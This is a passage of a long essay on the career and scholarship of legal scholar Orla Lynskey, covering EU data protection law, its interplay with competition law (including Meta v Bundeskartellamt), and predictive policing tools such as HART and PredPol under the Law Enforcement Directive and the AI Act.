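# Orla Lynskey: her career and scholarship from EU data protection law to AI

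## Education, legal practice and university posts

Orla Lynskey is an Irish legal scholar who works on data protection law, the rules on collecting and using information about identifiable people. She has held the Chair of Law and Technology at University College London (UCL) since September 2024, after twelve years at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). According to her faculty profile at Notre Dame Law School, her research concerns "the effectiveness and coherence of digital regulation", focusing on data governance and digital rights. Her writing on data ranges from online advertising in 2011 to synthetic data (artificially generated data that can replace or supplement real-world data) in 2024.

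A data protection lawyer's expertise is relevant to AI because the law applies both to training AI systems and to using them. Developers train the systems on data, much of it about people, and companies and public bodies use them to sort, score or recognise people. *Large language models and data protection*, an August 2024 explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, is mostly about training. The group argues that developers of language models have scraped text from the web indiscriminately, and that the models can later reproduce personal details from that text or from what users typed in. It adds that AI companies struggle to honour people's existing data rights because of how the models work. A person can ask for a false entry about her in a database to be corrected, but a language model has no such entry because training spreads what the model has learned across billions of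 numerical settings.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the use of finished AI systems in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee had heard about AI that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause and scans faces in public places without consent. It listed privacy and data protection among the rights that AI may damage, along with equality and the right to an effective remedy. All three uses involve handling information about identifiable people, so data protection law is relevant whether or not any statute mentions AI. This matters more in the UK because, as the committee found, no single body there co-ordinates AI regulation.

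### Basic concepts of data protection law

Suppose a woman signs up for a supermarket's loyalty card. The supermarket holds her name, her address and a record of everything she buys. All of this is personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The purchase record counts even if it doesn't include her name, because the card number can be traced to her. If the supermarket combines all its customers' records into monthly sales totals that nobody can trace back to any customer, the totals are not personal data and data protection law does not apply to them.

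The supermarket is the controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed and is responsible for that processing. It remains the controller even if it pays a cloud company to store the records on its instructions. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, analysing and deleting them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has governed what the controller may do since May 2018. The supermarket needs a legal ground for each use of the woman's data, such as her consent or the need to carry out a contract with her. It must tell her what it does with the data, give her a copy if she asks, correct mistakes and, in some circumstances, delete the data. If it uses software to predict from her purchases whether she is about to switch to a rival shop, the prediction is also information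 relating to her, and the same duties apply. Each EU country has a data protection authority that enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the basic scheme is the same in London, where Lynskey teaches.

Laws this general leave a lot to interpretation, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, has the final say. If the woman sues the supermarket and the national judge is unsure what "personal data" means, the judge can pause the case and ask the Court. The answer binds that judge and settles the point for courts across the EU. The Court also interprets the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data in Article 8, separately from the right to privacy in Article 7.

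In 2015, Lynskey published an analysis in the *Modern Law Review* of a Court of Justice ruling that shows how much can depend on the definition of a controller. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about a forced property sale over his debts. Google argued that it was not a controller because its search engine indexed web pages without distinguishing personal data from other information. In May 2014, the Court ruled that a search engine operator is a controller, and that people can ask it to remove certain links from the results for their names. The ruling came under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of a controller has barely changed since.

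### Dublin, Bruges and Brussels

Lynskey took a first degree in law and French (LLB) at Trinity College Dublin, then a master's degree in European law (LLM) at the College of Europe in Bruges. *Orla Lynskey*, an entry on the executive education listing site Coursalytics, dates the first degree to 2000–2004 and the second to 2004–2005. The entry appears to reproduce an early LSE biography, and its dates for the period before 2012 are less certain than those from her universities.

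She stayed in Bruges for two more years as an academic assistant in the College's law department. The College is a small postgraduate institute that has long sent its graduates into the EU institutions and the law firms around them. It relies heavily on visiting professors, so its resident assistants do much of the day-to-day work with students.

From 2007 to 2009 she worked in Brussels on competition law, which restrains cartels, the abuse of market power and mergers that would harm competition. The College of Europe's current profile, *Orla Lynskey*, describes these two years as legal practice. According to Coursalytics, she was a legal adviser at Howrey, an American law firm, in 2007–2008 and a case handler at the European Commission's competition department in 2008–2009, and she spent a short period in 2009 at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, a large international firm headquartered in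 London. She therefore spent about a year in private practice and a year at the Commission, where she was on a temporary contract. The directory entry *Dr. Orla Lynskey* similarly mentions "public and private competition law practice in Brussels". She later drew on this experience of working both for companies and for the authority that investigates them when she wrote about data and market power.

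Her call to the Bar of England and Wales, which confers the title of barrister, came in 2008, again according to Coursalytics.

Her first two publications, both in LSE's list of 28 of her works (*Lynskey, Orla*), date from the same year, and neither is about data. One is an article with Anthony Dawes in the *Common Market Law Review*, "The ever-longer arm of EC law", on the extension of the European Community's competence, or legal power to act, into criminal law. (The Community was the main legal component of the EU until 2009.) The EU may legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and states had guarded criminal law closely. In September 2005 the Court of Justice ruled that the Community could require states to impose criminal penalties for serious environmental offences where these were needed to make its environmental rules effective. Lawyers then had to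 work out how far that reasoning went, including whether it applied to fields other than the environment.

The other work, with Jacques Bourgeois, is a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the EU's external relations. It is about how far the Community's legislature takes account of its World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations, with lessons from the European Parliament. The Court of Justice generally declines to strike down EU legislation for breaching WTO rules, so compliance depends a good deal on whether those who draft and vote on it pay attention to the rules.

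These are the interests of a general EU lawyer, concerned with the powers of the EU institutions and the rules that bind them when they use those powers. In 2008, a reader would have had little reason to expect her to make a career in data protection.

### Cambridge, the LSE and UCL

Lynskey turned to data protection during her doctorate at the University of Cambridge, where Coursalytics places her as a researcher from 2009 to 2012. The timing was useful because the Charter of Fundamental Rights became legally binding in December 2009, and nobody had yet worked out the meaning of its right to data protection in much detail. *Orla Lynskey*, a profile from LSTS, a law and technology research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes her doctoral research as a study of personal data as both a matter of dignity and an economic asset, and of the limits of individual control over it. Her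 first listed publication in the field was a 2011 article in the *European Law Review* on EU regulation of online behavioural advertising, which tracks people's browsing to choose which advertisements to show them. She also kept up her earlier subjects during the doctorate, teaching competition law at the LSE as a guest teacher and supervising Cambridge students in EU law.

She joined the LSE's law department in September 2012, according to an earlier College of Europe profile. The European Commission had proposed the GDPR that January, so her years at the LSE covered its negotiation, its adoption in 2016 and the first six years of its application. *Orla Lynskey*, a speaker profile from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, shows that she was still an assistant professor after her book appeared in 2015, teaching digital rights, information technology law and EU law. Coursalytics lists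 her as a visiting researcher at the University of New South Wales in Australia in 2016. By November 2018 she was an associate professor, according to the FTC's *Speaker Bios* (2018) for hearings at the US Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer protection agency.

Judging by the LSE list, she had changed fields thoroughly. Of its 28 items, 26 date from 2011 or later, and most of these concern data protection, privacy or the power of online platforms. Besides the works discussed in later sections, they include a chapter on Article 8 of the Charter and an article with Giulia Gentile on enforcing the GDPR across national borders. In 2020 she also published a general report on the EU's new data protection regime for the International Federation of European Law, an association of national societies of EU lawyers. Writing a general report involves drawing together separate reports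 from many countries, which requires understanding how one EU text works in a couple of dozen legal systems.

In September 2024 she moved across London to UCL's Faculty of Laws as Chair of Law and Technology. According to the European University Institute's profile *Orla Lynskey*, she teaches undergraduates internet law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) at UCL, and a master's course called Privacy, Data and Surveillance Law. She is also the faculty's Vice Dean for equality, diversity and inclusion.

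Lynskey holds two visiting posts alongside her UCL position. She is a visiting professor at the College of Europe, where she was once a student and then an assistant. *Orla Lynskey*, her entry on the college's alumni site, lists her under the European Legal Studies Department and the European Law and Economic Analysis programme. She is also a Global Distinguished Professor on the London programme of Notre Dame Law School, an American school, where she gives a seminar on EU digital regulation.

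### Editorial work

Lynskey is also joint editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal. The journal's page lists Nora Ni Loideain and Lynskey as editors-in-chief, followed by four editors: Jef Ausloos, Luca Belli, Edward Dove and Elif Küzeci. Lynskey's Notre Dame and EUI profiles also include "joint" in her title, while her College of Europe profile has only "Editor-in-Chief".

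*International Data Privacy Law* first appeared in 2011. In its *General Instructions* for authors, the editors describe it as the first double-blind peer-reviewed law journal with an international outlook to deal only with data protection and privacy. In double-blind review, the author and the reviewers do not know each other's identities. The editor-in-chief of such a journal typically reads submissions, rejects unsuitable ones and finds reviewers for the rest. When the reviewers disagree, as they often do, the editor decides whether to publish, reject or ask for another draft. Over several years, these decisions influence which questions a small field considers worth debating. Lynskey was a general editor of the journal in 2018. By 2024 she was joint editor-in-chief, according to *Orla Lynskey*, a speaker page from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees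 the EU institutions' own use of personal data.

The *Modern Law Review* covers every area of law, and a section editor handles the submissions to one part of it and sees accepted pieces through to print. Lynskey was its case-note editor in 2018. A case note is a short critical commentary on a single judgment, such as her own piece on the Google ruling. The EUI now describes her as an articles editor, which would put her in charge of longer research papers on any area of law. Earlier in her LSE years, she was also an editor of the *European Law Blog* and a member of the editorial board of the *European Data Protection Law Review*.

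## The 2015 book, competition law and policy advice

### Data protection as a right of its own

Lynskey's first book, *The foundations of EU data protection law* (2015), grew out of her Cambridge doctorate. It disputes the common assumption that data protection is merely part of the right to privacy. The EU first passed data protection rules in 1995, largely so that personal data could move freely between its member states. She argues that those rules have developed from market regulation into a fundamental right, and that this right gives people more control over more kinds of data than the right to privacy does.

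The rights to privacy and data protection overlap but differ in scope. A stranger who peers through a woman's window intrudes on her privacy, but data protection law does not apply unless he records what he sees. Her name in a public list of company directors is hardly private, yet it is personal data. She can ask a company that copies the list what it is doing with her name and, in some circumstances, make it stop.

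Lynskey wants EU law to recognise this element of control explicitly. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where the Constitutional Court held in 1983 that people must in principle be able to decide whether and how others use their data. But neither Article 8 of the Charter nor the 1995 directive mentions people's control over their data, and the EU courts had tended to conflate data protection with privacy. Privacy also covers more than secrets. *Grappling with 'Data Power'* (Lynskey, 2019) cites rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, that a state can interfere with someone's private life just by systematically storing public information about them. The book's claim therefore seems stronger on the kind of control people get, such as getting copies of their data and having it corrected or deleted, than on the range of data covered.

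The 2014 Google ruling was a good test of the argument because the newspaper notices about Mario Costeja González's debts were public. A Spanish ministry had ordered their publication, and the newspaper could lawfully keep them online. Google still had to remove its links to them if its processing broke the directive, for instance because the information was outdated or irrelevant. Lynskey (2015), in *Control over personal data in a digital age*, reads this as implicit support for control over personal data, whether or not the data are private.

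Lynskey objects to the popular label for the ruling, the "right to be forgotten". Costeja González's case depended on whether Google's processing complied with the directive. He did not have to show that the links harmed him, and harm alone would not have been enough. She also criticises the Court for not referring directly to freedom of expression. The Court had reasoned that a search engine affects privacy more than a newspaper's website does, because it gathers scattered information about a person and spreads it widely. Lynskey points out that, for the same reasons, removing a link restricts access to information more than removing a single web page would. The ruling also left Google, a company with commercial interests, to decide what the public has an interest in knowing.

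She defends the ruling, and with it the broad reach of data protection law, which she later came to question. But she doubts that people can exercise much control in practice, and writes that it was "arguably naïve" to expect this in an era of big data. The law requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes, but a company mining huge datasets for correlations doesn't know in advance what it will find. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops had already called individual control one of the fallacies on which data protection law rests, and argued that the field had to look for other regulatory tools. Lynskey accepts that he might be right and turns to competition law, which she had practised in Brussels.

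### From consent to competition law

EU law often lets a company process people's personal data if they consent, but only if they consent freely. If a student's classmates arrange all their work on one social network, she can refuse its data terms only by cutting herself off from them, so it is doubtful that her consent is free. LSE's *Pursuing effective data protection*, an account of how Lynskey's research influenced policy, traces this point to the book. A rival network with better terms would give the student a real choice, but competition authorities paid little attention to data terms when deciding which companies could merge.

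The LSE lists three proposals that followed. Competition authorities should count data protection as part of consumer welfare, the standard that guides their enforcement and usually means lower prices, more choice and better products. Data-driven mergers should also face a separate non-competition assessment, and regulators working on data should cooperate.

Lynskey developed these ideas with Francisco Costa-Cabral, a competition law scholar. They began with a 2015 working paper, *The internal and external constraints of data protection on competition law*, and refined it in *Family Ties* (2017), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*. The article is more cautious about consumer welfare than the LSE's summary. Costa-Cabral and Lynskey deny adding non-economic aims to the consumer welfare standard. They argue that data terms are already part of the quality, choice and innovation on which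 companies compete.

If a dominant social network doubled its subscription fee overnight, a competition authority could compare the two prices and ask what justified the rise. If the network is free and doubles the data it collects, the authority has no price to compare and no obvious way to tell whether the collection is excessive. Costa-Cabral and Lynskey propose that it use data protection law as a standard. A breach of that law would be a clear sign that the network was exploiting its users. Even a lawful change could count as exploitation if users had to accept much worse data terms to keep their accounts, just as a sudden and unjustified price rise can. In both situations, the authority would still have to link the conduct to competition over data protection.

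There was precedent for this kind of borrowing. In *AstraZeneca* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a dominant drug company had broken competition law by deceiving public authorities to obtain exclusive patent rights. But in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about banks sharing information on borrowers, the Court had said that the sensitivity of personal data was not, as such, a matter for competition law. Costa-Cabral and Lynskey answer that this rules out using competition law to enforce data protection for its own sake, which they do not propose.

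They also argue that the Charter limits what the Commission can do in competition cases, even where companies don't compete on data protection. For instance, the Commission could not accept a remedy that infringed people's data protection rights. A French case from 2014 shows how competition law and data protection can be reconciled. The French competition authority ordered GDF Suez, a dominant gas supplier, to share customer data with its rivals, on terms it had worked out with the data protection authority. GDF Suez first had to write to its customers and give them 30 days to object.

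The proposal for a separate merger test borrows from media law. When media companies merge, EU countries can examine the effect on media plurality separately from the effect on competition. Costa-Cabral and Lynskey suggest that a body such as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) could examine data protection in the same way. Their main example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The Commission looked at how the deal would affect online advertising and left privacy concerns to data protection law. Facebook had assured the Commission that users of the two services would have to link their accounts themselves. The Commission found that Facebook had given it incorrect or misleading information about automatic matching and, as Lynskey recounts, fined the company €110 million in 2017.

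Many competition lawyers objected to this. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2016 that she saw no need to use competition enforcement to fix privacy problems. Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry, two American critics, argued that users largely ignore data terms and that a product with worse privacy may be cheaper or better in other ways, which makes the harm hard to isolate. Maureen Ohlhausen, then a US Federal Trade Commissioner, and Alexander Okuliar feared that authorities who pursued privacy harms would have no principle for deciding where to stop.

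Costa-Cabral and Lynskey have a reasonable answer to Ohlhausen and Okuliar, since data protection law sets out in some detail what companies may do. Their response on users' indifference to privacy is weaker. They suggest that users may look indifferent because powerful companies offer them no choice, and that a minority who care could keep a company in check. Their best evidence is the Commission's observation that many WhatsApp users switched services over privacy after Facebook announced the purchase. But they acknowledge that whether enough people care in a given market is an empirical question, and the article doesn't try to answer it.

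Costa-Cabral and Lynskey do least to answer the objection that the Commission would soon have to consider everything. If it must respect data protection when it decides a merger, it seems that it must also respect social and environmental rights. They accept this, on the grounds that the Charter binds the Commission to all of these rights. Their position is consistent, but they concede much of what the critics predicted and leave officials without a method for weighing a right against an efficiency gain. They also mention data protection lawyers' worry that encouraging companies to compete over personal data could legitimise a trade that legislators never intended.

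### Data power

By 2019 Lynskey had concluded that market power was too narrow a concept for the largest platforms. Authorities define a market by asking whether customers would switch supplier after a small price rise, which makes little sense for a free service. They may also treat eBay and Facebook as competitors for advertisers, though shoppers would not see them as interchangeable. She proposed the term "data power" for the power that comes from controlling data flows, above all the power to profile people and influence their opinions.

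Lynskey argues that size already matters in data protection law, though only indirectly. The Court of Justice refused to exempt small operators and applied the rules to Mrs Lindqvist, who had put details of her church colleagues on a website. Once the rules apply, however, a controller's duties under the GDPR increase with the risk to people. In the Google ruling, the Court treated the search engine's ubiquity as making the interference with people's rights worse. Lynskey infers that lawmakers would be justified in placing a "special responsibility" on companies with data power, like the one that competition law places on dominant companies.

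The inference is plausible but loose. As she notes, the EU dropped most of the special treatment the Commission had proposed for small businesses in the GDPR. Critics had pointed out that a tiny fitness app can hold a lot of sensitive data, while a textile manufacturer with thousands of employees may hold very little. This is a good reason to regulate according to the amount and sensitivity of data, but it doesn't show that the largest holders need their own legal category.

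Lynskey considers several remedies and the problems with each. Better enforcement of data protection law would help, but the law still relies heavily on individuals. Breaking up the companies would require a clear account of which ones to break up and why. Regulators could instead treat the companies' data as a public utility and make them share it with rivals, but then more companies would hold copies of people's personal data. She prefers the separate merger test as perhaps the least radical option, but admits it would be hard to say how much data is too much.

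A merger test would also miss data that companies obtain by agreement, an objection that Ohlhausen and Okuliar had raised. In one of Lynskey's own examples, which involved no merger, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the data of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, without the patients' consent. The Martens Centre (2025), the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, cites the article in a policy brief on the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

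### Advice to public bodies

Lynskey's work on competition law brought her into policy debates. On 23 September 2016 the EDPS published Opinion 8/2016, about how regulators in different fields could protect fundamental rights more consistently as companies use big data. It proposed a "Digital Clearing House" through which these regulators could work together. According to the LSE, the opinion cites her research for the idea that data protection can sometimes serve as a benchmark in competition law.

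In 2018 the European Commission set up a stakeholder group to support the application of the GDPR, and Lynskey was one of its five individual experts. On 26 June that year she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee for its inquiry *The internet: to regulate or not to regulate?* In its report, *Regulating in a digital world*, the committee recommended that the government consider a public-interest test for data-driven mergers, which is very close to her proposal. She gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 19 June 2019, for its inquiry into the right to privacy and the digital revolution, and appeared before it again in 2020.

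She also advised organisations outside government. In 2020 BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, made her one of four academic advisers on its project *Consumer Protection 2.0*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body working on data and AI, also appointed her as an adviser that year. The institute has argued in its project on rethinking data that there are stark power imbalances between people, corporations and states, a concern close to that of her 2019 article. She wrote an expert statement for Privacy International on Google's plan to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, and the group included it in a submission to the Commission.

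Her most direct contribution to law-making was co-writing the Commonwealth's Model Provisions on Data Protection, which ministers adopted in 2022. Governments without a data protection law can use the provisions, which are not binding, as a starting draft.

### How much influence?

In a case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the LSE says that Lynskey's research "directly influenced" major legal and policy proposals and was "instrumental" in shaping the approach of the EDPS. The Framework is a national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each British university gets. Universities submit these case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia, so they have a strong incentive to present the most favourable version. Lynskey published the same text on an LSE blog in 2022 with most of the pronouns changed, so the post adds no independent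 support.

The claim about the EDPS is partly right. Opinion 8/2016 cites Lynskey, and her working paper with Costa-Cabral had appeared the year before. But the EDPS had been calling for closer links between the two fields since a preliminary opinion in March 2014, and Simonetta Vezzoso (2020), in *All happy families are alike*, credits it with setting out the roadmap then. The LSE describes the 2016 opinion as a significant shift in position. On consumer welfare, the EDPS became more cautious, as Costa-Cabral and Lynskey observe in a footnote. In 2014 it had wanted a new concept of consumer harm that included violations of data protection rights, but in 2016 it did not pursue the idea.

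The LSE also counts the Commission's references to data protection, finding one in its Facebook/WhatsApp decision of 2014 and 26 in its 2016 decision on Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, where it called privacy "an important parameter of competition". This suggests that the Commission's thinking had changed. But the count exaggerates the change, because the 2014 decision had already discussed privacy as something on which messaging apps compete. Nor does it show what caused the change. The 2017 article was not yet in print, although the book, the working paper and an online draft were available. Others were making similar arguments, including the French and German competition authorities, who suggested in a joint report of May 2016 that data privacy rules might be a useful benchmark for exploitation.

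The House of Lords recommendation is better evidence because the LSE can point to her testimony, the committee's use of it and a proposal that matches hers. But the committee asked the government only to consider such a test.

### *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*

The Court of Justice addressed part of her argument on 4 July 2023. The case began in March 2016, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened an investigation into Facebook (now Meta). Costa-Cabral and Lynskey later discussed the investigation in their article. Facebook was collecting data about its users from other websites, apps and services such as Instagram, and linking it to their Facebook accounts. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt found that this broke the GDPR and was an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Meta challenged the decision, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice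 whether a competition authority could find that a company had broken the GDPR.

A competition authority can find that a company has breached the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces the formal ruling in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), and Inge Graef (2023), in *Meta platforms*, calls it the main outcome of the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that a company's compliance with the GDPR may be "a vital clue" to whether it is competing by normal means. It added that access to personal data had become a significant parameter of competition. The Court credited this point to the Commission, which nine years earlier had treated the privacy concerns about Facebook and WhatsApp as outside competition law.

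This is close to the yardstick that Costa-Cabral and Lynskey had proposed. Like them, the Court treats a breach as evidence of abuse and does not let a competition authority enforce the GDPR for its own sake. The Bundeskartellamt put the result a little more strongly in its statement on the ruling, *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*, saying that competition authorities "must" take data protection rules into consideration. The Court said only that it may be necessary to examine them.

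The Court partly agreed with Lynskey on consent. It held that a dominant company's users can still give valid consent, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they gave it freely, and the company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse data processing that isn't necessary for the service without having to stop using it. If necessary, Meta may charge "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent service without that processing. In 2019 Lynskey had quoted the American scholar Frank Pasquale on the absence of such a paid option.

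The Court also made cooperation between regulators a legal duty. A competition authority must check whether a data protection authority, or the Court itself, has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and it cannot depart from that decision. If it has doubts, it must consult, but it may proceed if it gets no reply within a reasonable time. Ribera Martínez (2023), in *Getting Clued Into The Interplay Between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law*, detects an implicit reprimand to the Bundeskartellamt for overstretching its powers. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's remarks that the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities in 2018 and appeared to have done what was required.

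The ruling does little to advance her merger proposal, because the case concerned only abuse of dominance. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, suggests that the same reasoning could apply to the Commission, which reviews the largest mergers in the EU. That might lead the Commission to take data protection more seriously as an aspect of competition, but it would not create the separate fundamental rights test, run by a different body, that Lynskey has argued for since 2017.

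## Predictive policing and the limits of data protection law

The police also have power over people through data. In predictive policing, they use data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. In *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019), published in the same year as her article on data power, Lynskey asks how much EU data protection law helps the people these forecasts affect. She calls the protection "precarious". It is uncertain whether the law applies to some of the systems, and where it does, its main rule on automated decisions is easy to avoid.

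### Forecasts about places and people

Some systems make what Lynskey calls systemic predictions, about when and where crimes will happen. Her example is PredPol, a web application that more than 60 American police departments and Kent Police in England used. Its developers, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the idea from the study of earthquakes. Just as a tremor makes aftershocks more likely, a burglary seems to make further burglaries nearby more likely for a while. PredPol forecasts hotspots from the type, location, and date and time of each recorded crime, without using anyone's name.

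Other systems make predictions about individuals. In Chicago, the police analysed networks of people they had arrested and drew up a "heat list" of those likely to be involved in serious crime. They then wrote to the people on the list about the charges they would face if they offended.

Lynskey looks most closely at a British tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary developed with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. They built it using data on about 104,000 occasions when the police took someone into custody between 2008 and 2012. HART estimated a suspect's risk of reoffending from 34 facts, 29 of which concerned past offending. The others were age, gender, two kinds of postcode information and the number of police intelligence reports on the suspect. Officers could offer suspects rated as moderate risk a place on a rehabilitation programme.

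HART was 62.8% accurate, down from the 68.5% estimated when it was built. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, since releasing a dangerous person seemed the worse mistake. They acknowledged that officers who took the ratings as decisive might treat an unacceptable number of low- and medium-risk people as high-risk. A suspect wrongly rated high-risk could miss the rehabilitation programme.

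### Two laws for police data

The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR, governs personal data that police and criminal justice authorities use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. The GDPR therefore does not cover most police work. Each member state has to write the Directive into national law, so the details vary. Before the Directive, no EU law governed how a police force used data within its own country, so the Charter did not apply there either.

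Which law applies depends on who is using the data and why. When a police force sends crime records to a private company that makes forecasts for it, the Directive covers the transfer. If the force sends the same records to social services for purposes other than law enforcement, the GDPR applies instead. A private company that analyses data to prevent crime is subject to the GDPR unless national law has given it public powers for that purpose. Neither law covers national security, and Lynskey expects governments to dispute the boundary between policing and national security, for instance over political protests.

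The Directive and the GDPR can both apply to a single tool. Durham's records of a suspect's offences came under the Directive, but some of HART's postcode information came from Experian, a commercial data broker whose profiling came under the GDPR. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Experian's categories included "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Lynskey suggests that using such profiles could discriminate indirectly, even though ethnicity was not among the 34 facts HART used. A suspect who wanted to contest his rating might have to challenge the police under the Directive and Experian under the GDPR.

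### Are the data personal?

Both laws apply only to personal data. HART's inputs and ratings easily qualify because they concern an identified suspect. PredPol is a harder case because a map of burglary hotspots isn't about anybody in particular. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The police use PredPol's map to decide how to treat people in the hotspots, so it might count as personal data because of its purpose or effect.

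The person must also be identifiable. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a website visitor's IP address could be personal data for the German state, which ran the website, even though the state needed help from the visitor's internet provider to identify him. Lynskey reasons that the police could similarly combine PredPol's data with CCTV footage or mobile phone records to work out who had been at a crime scene.

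The obstacle is an earlier ruling, *YS* (2014), about immigrants who wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the analysis was not their personal data, partly because they could not check or correct it as data protection law intends. Lynskey objects that a court should decide whether the law applies before deciding which rights the person can use. The Court seemed to accept this in *Nowak*, but it distinguished *YS* without overruling it. A court could therefore still find that data protection law does not cover PredPol's calculations, or the stage at which HART turned 34 facts into a rating.

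A simpler argument that PredPol's inputs are personal data is that the record of a burglary at a particular address concerns the people who live there, and the police know who they are. This would protect the victims of past burglaries, but not a young man whom officers stop because he is walking through a hotspot. Lynskey's argument from purpose and effect could help him. As she points out, people in his position are badly placed to work out these arguments for themselves.

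### Getting round the prohibition

Automated decisions are those a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit such decisions if they have an adverse legal effect or a significant effect on the person. Article 22 of the GDPR is similar but is worded as a right not to be subject to them. The Directive looks stricter because it makes no exception for consent, which would mean little if given in police custody.

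However, a member state can lift the prohibition by passing a law. The Directive requires that law to give people at least the right to have a human intervene, while the GDPR also lets them express their view and contest the decision. The law must also comply with the Charter, and the Directive bans outright any profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Still, Lynskey is right that the prohibition is weak, because governments can lift it for their own police.

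The police can also avoid the prohibition by involving an officer, since it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". HART's designers meant it to advise custody officers. An officer who weighs the rating against what he knows about the suspect is making his own decision. If he follows the rating every time, Lynskey argues, the decision is automated in practice. The suspect would find it hard to know which had happened, and the Directive doesn't expressly require the police to tell him about automated decision-making.

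Even a fully automated forecast might not affect anyone enough to meet the legal threshold. The police could argue that a HART rating was only an interim step and that it was the officer's decision that affected the suspect. With PredPol, it is unclear whether the stigma of living in a hotspot would be enough, or whether a resident would have to show harm specific to her. The Court of Justice has not paid much attention to this problem. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), it suggested that keeping communications data from particular geographic areas would be better than keeping everyone's.

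Lynskey acknowledges that she doesn't cover who the controller is or how the Directive's general safeguards apply. Both questions matter to her conclusion. PredPol ran on central servers outside the police forces' control, so it is unclear whether the police, the company or both were responsible for it. The general safeguards include fairness and accuracy, and a tool that is wrong more than a third of the time might breach them whether or not Article 11 applies. Lynskey makes a good case that the prohibition on automated decisions gives little protection, but she doesn't show that the rest of the Directive gives as little.

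Lynskey ends with a question from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum. Researchers had worked hard to make automated decisions fair and transparent, but Powles and Nissenbaum asked whether people should build such systems at all.

### Later law: SCHUFA and the AI Act

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time on 7 December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

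The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording the law firm Michalsons quotes. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must then comply with Article 22. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

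This weakens the argument that a HART rating is only an interim step. The ruling concerns the GDPR, not the Directive, but the two provisions use similar language, and a court could well read them alike. The reasoning applies less well to policing. The Court worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A police force that has built its own tool can't claim not to know how it works. The parties could also dispute in each case how strongly officers relied on the rating.

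The ruling leaves the exception for national laws in place. The Court sent the case back to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law permitted the scoring. Lynskey had identified this kind of exception in the Directive.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to answering her closing question because it bans some predictive systems outright. Nobody may sell or use an AI system to predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August that year, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

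The AI Act's ban covers only predictions about people, so it doesn't affect a system like PredPol that forecasts places. The word "solely" also raises the same problem here as in the Directive. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A tool like HART would have a fair chance of falling outside the ban, since officers used it on people they had already arrested and made the final decision themselves. A system like Chicago's heat list seems more likely to be banned, though its defenders would say that arrest records are facts and not mere profiling. Neither the AI Act nor the SCHUFA ruling binds the British police, because the UK has left the EU.

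### A law that applies to everyone

Lynskey's short piece *Delivering Data Protection* (2020), in the *German Law Journal*, discusses the worry that data protection was becoming a "law of everything". The phrase comes from the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, who had argued that even weather data could be personal. Her example was a Dutch project that combined rainfall and wind readings with other data to predict and prevent trouble in a street full of bars.

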